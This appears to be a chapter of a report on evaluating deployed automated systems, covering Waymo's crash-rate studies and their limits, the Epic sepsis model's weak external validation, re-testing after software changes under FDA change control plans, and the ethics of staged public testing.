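The newest peer-reviewed comparison is *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. It used 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The journal Traffic Injury Prevention has accepted the study, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

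The study combined 2023 police data on human crashes on surface streets with traffic counts by place and hour. It used these to calculate how often human drivers would have crashed if they had driven in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's cars. The adjustment matters because the taxis drive a lot late at night, when people crash more.

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with the adjusted human rate | 95% confidence interval |
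|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

The adjustment raised the human rates by between 41% and 71%, but this accounts for only part of the 82% reduction in injury crashes. Without the largest of these increases, the reduction would still be about 69%.

The evidence is thinner for crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where the difference was statistically significant only between midnight and 4 a.m. and, on weekdays, between 8 p.m. and midnight. Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. They imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

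Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers on deaths alone. In the cities and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles on surface streets. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles in the study would have included about one fatal crash. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Even 271 million miles would include only about six at the human rate. Waymo says it cannot yet draw a conclusion about fatal crashes, and it also leaves out freeways because it has driven too little on them.

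### Independent criticism

Critics often object that Waymo supplies much of the evidence about itself. Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, reports that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research the company highlights, and that most of the driving took place in cities, away from fast roads. Waymo replies that the papers went through peer review, that researchers can use the raw data, and that the human benchmarks cover comparable driving.

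The IIHS study tests the first part of this objection because Waymo did not write it. However, it is a preprint submitted to a journal, and it still depends on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers (rate ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

The researchers had to decide which crashes to count for this figure. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, whereas human drivers often don't report minor damage such as a dented bumper. The researchers read a description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 64 of the 372 reported crashes involving driverless Waymo cars.

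If the team had kept all 372 crashes, Waymo's rate would have been 80% higher than the human rate, though the comparison would have been unfair. The two rates would be equal if 203 crashes counted, which would mean the team had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 it left out, or nearly half. Some of its judgements are surely debatable, but errors on that scale seem unlikely.

The study's results for categories with few crashes are much less certain. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected at the human rate, but the interval runs from about a third of that rate to almost four times it. The single pedestrian crash is just as hard to interpret. In Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes, its rate was 3% above the human one. Waymo's later figures for cyclists are more encouraging, with 9 injury crashes against an expected 65.

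Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, which also complicates the injury figures because fewer people could get hurt. Waymo points out that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by a similar proportion. This answers the objection well for the overall comparison, but it doesn't show how much safer a passenger is.

None of this evidence extends to other companies. *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026) explains that these companies must report crashes but not miles, so researchers cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the types of crashes that all the companies report, but this method cannot show how often any company's cars crash. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the president of IIHS accepts that the cars are safer on a limited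 scale but says the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

A crash rate can also miss dangerous behaviour. According to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, regulators investigated Waymo after its cars passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. The software could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software and later issued a recall, but officials in Austin reported more incidents after the update. Passing a school bus without hitting a child doesn't add to the crash count, and neither does blocking a junction, as some Waymo cars did during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

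### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before independent researchers had published a thorough evaluation, and it performed worse in use than Epic had reported.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's model with whether patients developed sepsis during 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert setting studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients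 with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

Epic replied that the study had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Tuning the alert setting can reduce false alarms or catch more patients, but improving one worsens the other. It cannot improve the 63%, because that figure is calculated across every possible setting.

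In 2022, Epic revised the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues reported in 2024 that the original model did hardly better than chance when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture. Some of its apparent skill may have come from signs that doctors already suspected an infection. Training the revised model locally should help it fit each hospital, but it gives each hospital a slightly different model, which needs its own validation.

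Shadow running would have suited this product well. A hospital can calculate the scores for a few months without showing them to anyone, then compare them with patients' diagnoses before any nurse responds to an alert.

### What to repeat after a change

Evidence about a system no longer applies once the system changes. Littlewood's advice to restart the count after every fix is cautious, but it limits what a maker can claim. If the hospital's robots make 200 deliveries a day and the maker updates the software every month, no version completes more than about 6,000 deliveries. However long the service runs, the 3/n bound for the current version never falls below about 0.05%.

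Waymo combines the miles driven on all its software releases. It says that separating them by release would leave too few crashes for useful statistics, and that researchers have long combined different versions in studies of devices such as automatic emergency braking. The combined figures are good evidence about the effect of Waymo's service so far, and some evidence that its approval process works. They cannot show that next month's release is safe, and Waymo relies on its release tests for that.

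Between these extremes, a maker can keep some evidence if it can explain why the change doesn't affect that evidence. For the hospital robot, a reasonable division might look like this.

| Change | Evidence the maker may keep | Evidence it must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the route-planning code | Braking tests; tests of the bumper circuit; staff training, if the controls are the same | All repository checks and simulated deliveries; paired trials on the affected routes; a short period with an attendant |
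| Retrained person-detection network | Tests of the hardware and of the unchanged code | All detection tests, because any weight may have changed; shadow running; a period with an attendant |
| New camera | Braking tests; emergency drills | Calibration, timing and detection tests; the comparison of simulated with real images; paired trials |
| New hospital | Tests of the same robot and software that don't depend on the building | The hazard analysis for the site; tests on its floors and lifts; staff training and drills; every stage from shadow running onwards |

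The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal way to agree on such repeats in advance. AI medical devices may need frequent adjustment, and a new marketing application for each change would be slow. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains. The FDA published guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a further version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

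A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

The robot may not count as a medical device, but its maker could borrow the method. The maker's plan might let engineers retrain the person-detection network on new ward images, keeping the same cameras and type of network. The new version would have to find at least as many people as the old one on a fixed set of images not used for training. It would have to pass separately for wheelchair users, children and people lying on the floor, so that a better average couldn't hide a decline in one group. It would then do 300 deliveries in shadow mode and 300 on one robot with an attendant before the other robots received it. In the assessment of effects, the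 maker would note that a more sensitive network may brake more often and block corridors.

A new camera would be outside this plan, so the maker would need fresh approval. The method works only if the maker defines the permitted changes narrowly. A plan that allowed "improvements to perception" would permit almost any change, and the committee would have approved changes it could not have assessed.

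### Is it right to test a system on the public?

Pedestrians did not agree to take part in Waymo's staged service, and patients in a corridor may have no way to avoid a robot. People can still be killed when exposure is limited. In 2018, a car that Uber was testing with a human operator on board hit and killed a pedestrian.

Waymo's main answer is that delaying release also leads to deaths. It cites a RAND modelling study in which releasing cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is strong once a car is known to be safer than the drivers it replaces, but early in a staged service nobody knows that yet, and finding out is part of the service's purpose. An average benefit also doesn't settle what the company owes to the particular people it puts at risk, such as children leaving a school bus.

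Staged service is easiest to defend if earlier tests already make it likely that bystanders face no more risk than before. Each stage should expose only as many people as are needed to answer its question, and someone independent of the developer should have the power to stop it. The developer should compensate anyone it injures and publish what it learns, including the amount of use. Waymo does better than its competitors at publishing this information. Cruise stopped running driverless cars in October 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues judged 41 of its driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police, but they could not compare its crash rate with that of human drivers because they did not have its mileage.

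The argument from lives saved is much weaker for the hospital robot. Human driving kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, while a porter with a trolley rarely hurts anyone. The robot saves mostly time and money, so the hospital has less reason to accept extra risk to patients during the trial. The hospital should tell patients and staff about the trial, keep the robot away from people who cannot move aside, and still provide porters to any ward that opts out.
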